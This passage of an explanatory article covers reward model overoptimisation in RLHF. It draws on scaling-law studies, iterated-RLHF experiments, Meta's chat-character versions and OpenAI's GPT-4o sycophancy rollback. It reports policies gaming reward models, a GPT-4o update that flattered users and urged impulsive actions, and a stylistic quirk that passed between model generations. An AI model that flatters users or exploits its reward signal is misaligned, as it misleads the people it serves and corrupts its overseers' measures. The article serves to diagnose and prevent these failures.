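Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $b$ is how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. The gain peaks at $a^2/4b$, when $d=a/2b$. Halving $b$ therefore doubles both the distance the policy can move before quality starts to fall and the largest gain it can reach. With PPO the curve is $d(a-b\log d)$, which bends down more slowly. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. A KL penalty didn't improve the curve and only made training stop earlier along it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

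Some of the gap between score and quality is noise. If the score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is on average only 1 point better than the mean. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises the score. This noise can't explain why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing answers outside the range the reward model was trained on, as in the five-word example.

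DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the data ends.

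### Thin labels and contested labels

Overoptimisation is worse when labels are scarce, at least in simulations. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training for one pass on four times as many comparisons substantially improved true quality, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not improve it.

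Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes $\log(pM)$, the labels contain no further information for the policy to use, and more optimisation only adds risk. The logarithm makes extra safety expensive. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by just 12%.

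Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true quality grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, although for the smallest reward model a plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. When they added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, the same formula still fitted, though slightly less closely.

In both simulations, a single reward model defined which answer was better, and any noise was random. The evidence that contested labels also increase overoptimisation is indirect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that averaging contradictory judgements creates false correlations that a policy can exploit. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) adds that disagreement is more common on complex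 or ambiguous prompts. If so, the errors may depend on the answers, and the reassuring calculation about random noise would not apply.

A plausible mechanism is that small, irrelevant features decide close votes. Suppose two answers are equally useful and 55% of annotators pick the one that contains an emoji. The answer with the emoji then gets a reward 0.20 higher, and at β = 0.1 this multiplies its odds by more than 7. On a pair that annotators agree about, a real difference in quality would outweigh a bonus this small. One reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) learned a similar habit, giving high scores to answers that contained apologies, but nobody has shown that the habit came from contested pairs.

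### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Collecting new comparisons each round should help, because annotators then judge the current policy's answers. They would reject "Go to bed earlier tonight", and the reward model would learn that an answer can be too short. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of splitting the same total distance $d$ over $k$ rounds as $b\,d\log k$, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round. By this estimate, going from one round to two would add $0.69\,bd$, but going from three to four would add only $0.29\,bd$.

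Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the rounds instead of calculating them. A reward model with 7 billion parameters acted as the labeller. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the simulated labeller chose between them, and Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They compared options for three design choices:

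| Design choice | Options | Outcome after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | The latest round, a fixed-size sample from every round, or everything pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward models that score the answers | The latest one, the average or minimum of all their scores, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; combining scores helped much more at 160 million |
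| Starting policy | The original SFT model, the latest policy, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies | The SFT model was the most robust |

In the first round, the policy's true score collapsed once its KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model still had positive scores at that distance, however Wolf and colleagues combined the data. The improvements shrank after the third round, consistent with the $\log k$ estimate, and some overoptimisation remained under every design. Even where the reward model and the labeller gave similar average scores, their score distributions diverged again as the policy moved further from the SFT model.

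By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had learned from 4,000 comparisons and the others from 1,000. The model trained on the fixed-size sample from every round did only slightly better than the one trained on the latest round alone, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data rather than from mixing rounds. Reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments also needed more than 1,000 comparisons to become useful, though those experiments used different models.

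Continuing from the latest policy was the riskiest option. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, its answers lost variety, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. The blend improved steadily on average but could not fix the worst runs.

The experiments used a single labeller whose standard never changed, so they did not test the effect of disagreement. Pooling might not have performed best if the labelling instructions had changed between rounds. The reward models were also never trained on preferences that split 60–40 between people with different tastes.

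*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining does not reliably correct a reward model. The policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns, but ordinary training ignores this influence. If the policy concentrates on answers that the reward model overrates, retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In a simulation with a small neural network, the policy first approached the best answer and then drifted away from it. The drift was more likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

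The proposed remedy lowers the selection score of answers whose reward is likely to fall at the next update. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, the corrected policy beat the ordinary one in 63% of decided comparisons when the correction used the simulated labeller's true preferences. It won 55% when the correction was estimated from successive reward models, which is the version a company could use. These comparisons show that the correction helped, but not that the ordinary policy had become worse than the model it started from.

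The two sets of results may be compatible. The small simulation by Gauthier and colleagues kept only the 50 most recent examples for retraining, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all their data. A reward model that still has to fit old comparisons is less able to drift into error along with the policy.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these problems in a commercial product. It describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025. For each version, Meta collected recent conversations, had annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, trained new reward models, and then trained the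 chat model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

The questions annotators answered changed over time in response to user feedback, new features such as image generation, and faults that needed fixing. Annotators were always asked whether a reply refused without good reason and whether it sounded like a template. Nie and colleagues say they otherwise kept the guidelines as stable as they could, and they credit this for old and new batches of preferences working well together.

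Their reward models went out of date quickly. The table shows how often each one matched annotators' choices on logged conversations:

| Reward model's newest data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

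The reward model's accuracy on the next batch never exceeded 62%, and for conversations annotators held themselves it was between 50% and 55%, close to chance. New kinds of answer from the policy could explain this, but so could new prompts or changes in the questions. Retraining on each batch restored accuracy without reducing it on earlier batches.

Meta ran a seven-day test of each released version against the one already in use, with randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight versions raised both measures of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth reflects how regularly people used the characters during the test, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used them. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Adding image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7% by itself, so better preference training does not account for all of the gains.

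Version 12 was the exception. On user traffic, a reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, where the usual range for successful versions was 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, which came from Meta's annotators and staff, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to give answers that the reward model could not score reliably.

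Meta then adopted a rule that a new version's win rate by the reward model should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%, and began to treat a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. The next three versions followed the rule, and engagement recovered. The evidence for setting the limit at 65% is thin, because it rests on one failure and Meta made other changes at the same time, such as reducing the model's use of emojis, which had risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. Emojis alone can't have caused the failure, since version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%.

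The ceiling limits how far one version can move from the last, but a series of versions that each win 60% against the previous one could still end up far from the first. The ceiling could also hold back a version that really was much better. The result on internal traffic seems a more useful warning, because version 12 scored lower there than its predecessor on a reward model.

Engagement may not measure what users value. Someone who asks how to sleep better may be best served by a short answer that ends the conversation, but this would count as low depth. Depth can also rise when casual users give up, because the average then covers only the keener ones, although breadth should fall. When people use a product for entertainment, returning by choice is some evidence that they enjoy it. Other measures also improved, with unnecessary refusals to users falling from over 20% to under 5%. But a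 seven-day test is too short to reveal regret or dependence, and Meta's evaluation did not measure whether people thought their time was well spent.

Meta also tried predicting users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, but decided against using these predictions as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or saying good night, so a model trained on this signal would learn flattery. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to the useful clarifying questions before it. Meta used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers for SFT.

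### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

OpenAI ran into this difficulty with user feedback in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

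The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it called this an early assessment. Neither account gives the weight of the new signal or the result of training without it.

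The results of the standard tests before launch were generally good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called the decision "the wrong call".

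The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user tests looked good. It also planned to:

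- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process;
- let volunteers try some updates before release;
- give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it trains on;
- offer users more control over the model's personality.

This failure differed from that of Meta's version 12, where the live test contradicted the reward model. With GPT-4o, the live test agreed with the reward because users did at first like the answers. A ceiling on the reward model's win rate doesn't address this problem. Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that their simulations left out this source of error, a mismatch between the labels people give and what they want. More thumbs-up data would measure users' approval more precisely but wouldn't correct the mismatch.

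### A habit that spread between models

A less serious case shows how a reward's quirk can outlast the round in which it appeared. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The increase was larger still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. It mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

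A reward signal for playful language favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by almost the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI then found many answers with such words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Earlier models had written examples containing these words, and later models could learn the habit by imitating them.

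OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company instructed that model not to mention goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Restarting each round from an SFT model was the safest choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but it offers no protection if the SFT data already contain examples of an earlier policy's unwanted behavior.

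### Warning signs between rounds

A team can look for most of these problems before it releases a new version:

| What to check after each round | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| New human comparisons between the latest and previous models, on prompts kept out of training | The reward score rises but the human win rate does not |
| Win rates from reward models with different training data, or on different kinds of traffic | One is unusually high and another is below 50% |
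| The reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers from the latest policy | Accuracy falls towards 50% |
| Length, emojis, apologies and unusual words | A feature becomes more common, especially if it is also more common in winning answers |
| KL divergence from the original SFT model, as well as from the last version | Small steps add up to a large distance |
| The answers with the highest reward scores | Readers find them strange or unhelpful |
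| Tests of older skills and impressions from experienced testers | A skill declines, or several testers are uneasy without a clear reason |

Textbooks give similar advice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends tracking KL divergence, accuracy on held-out preferences, calibration and examples with extreme rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a high reward score cannot replace new human judgements. An AI judge that confidently picks winners on pairs that annotators disagree on cannot replace them either.

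The human check can be small. If people truly prefer the new model 55% of the time, about 780 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference, at a cost of perhaps a thousand dollars. Counting features of the answers, such as emoji, costs even less, but the reward model isn't always the cause when a feature becomes more common. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the answers before scoring them, and the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

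The choice of test pairs matters too. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair and trained reward models on all the labels. Accuracy stayed at about 59% when measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, but rose from 66.8% to 70.6% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Unanimous pairs are therefore better for detecting improvement, though they exclude the cases where a reward model could exaggerate a narrow majority.

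For those cases, a team needs a second set of contested pairs, each with many votes. While the vote on sleep stays at 60–40, A's lead should stay near 0.405. If the lead grows to 1 after a few rounds, the reward model predicts that 73% of annotators will choose A. Optimisation makes this error much larger. At β = 0.1, if the starting policy is equally likely to give either answer, the best policy's odds of giving A would be about 22,000 to 1 instead of 58 to 1.
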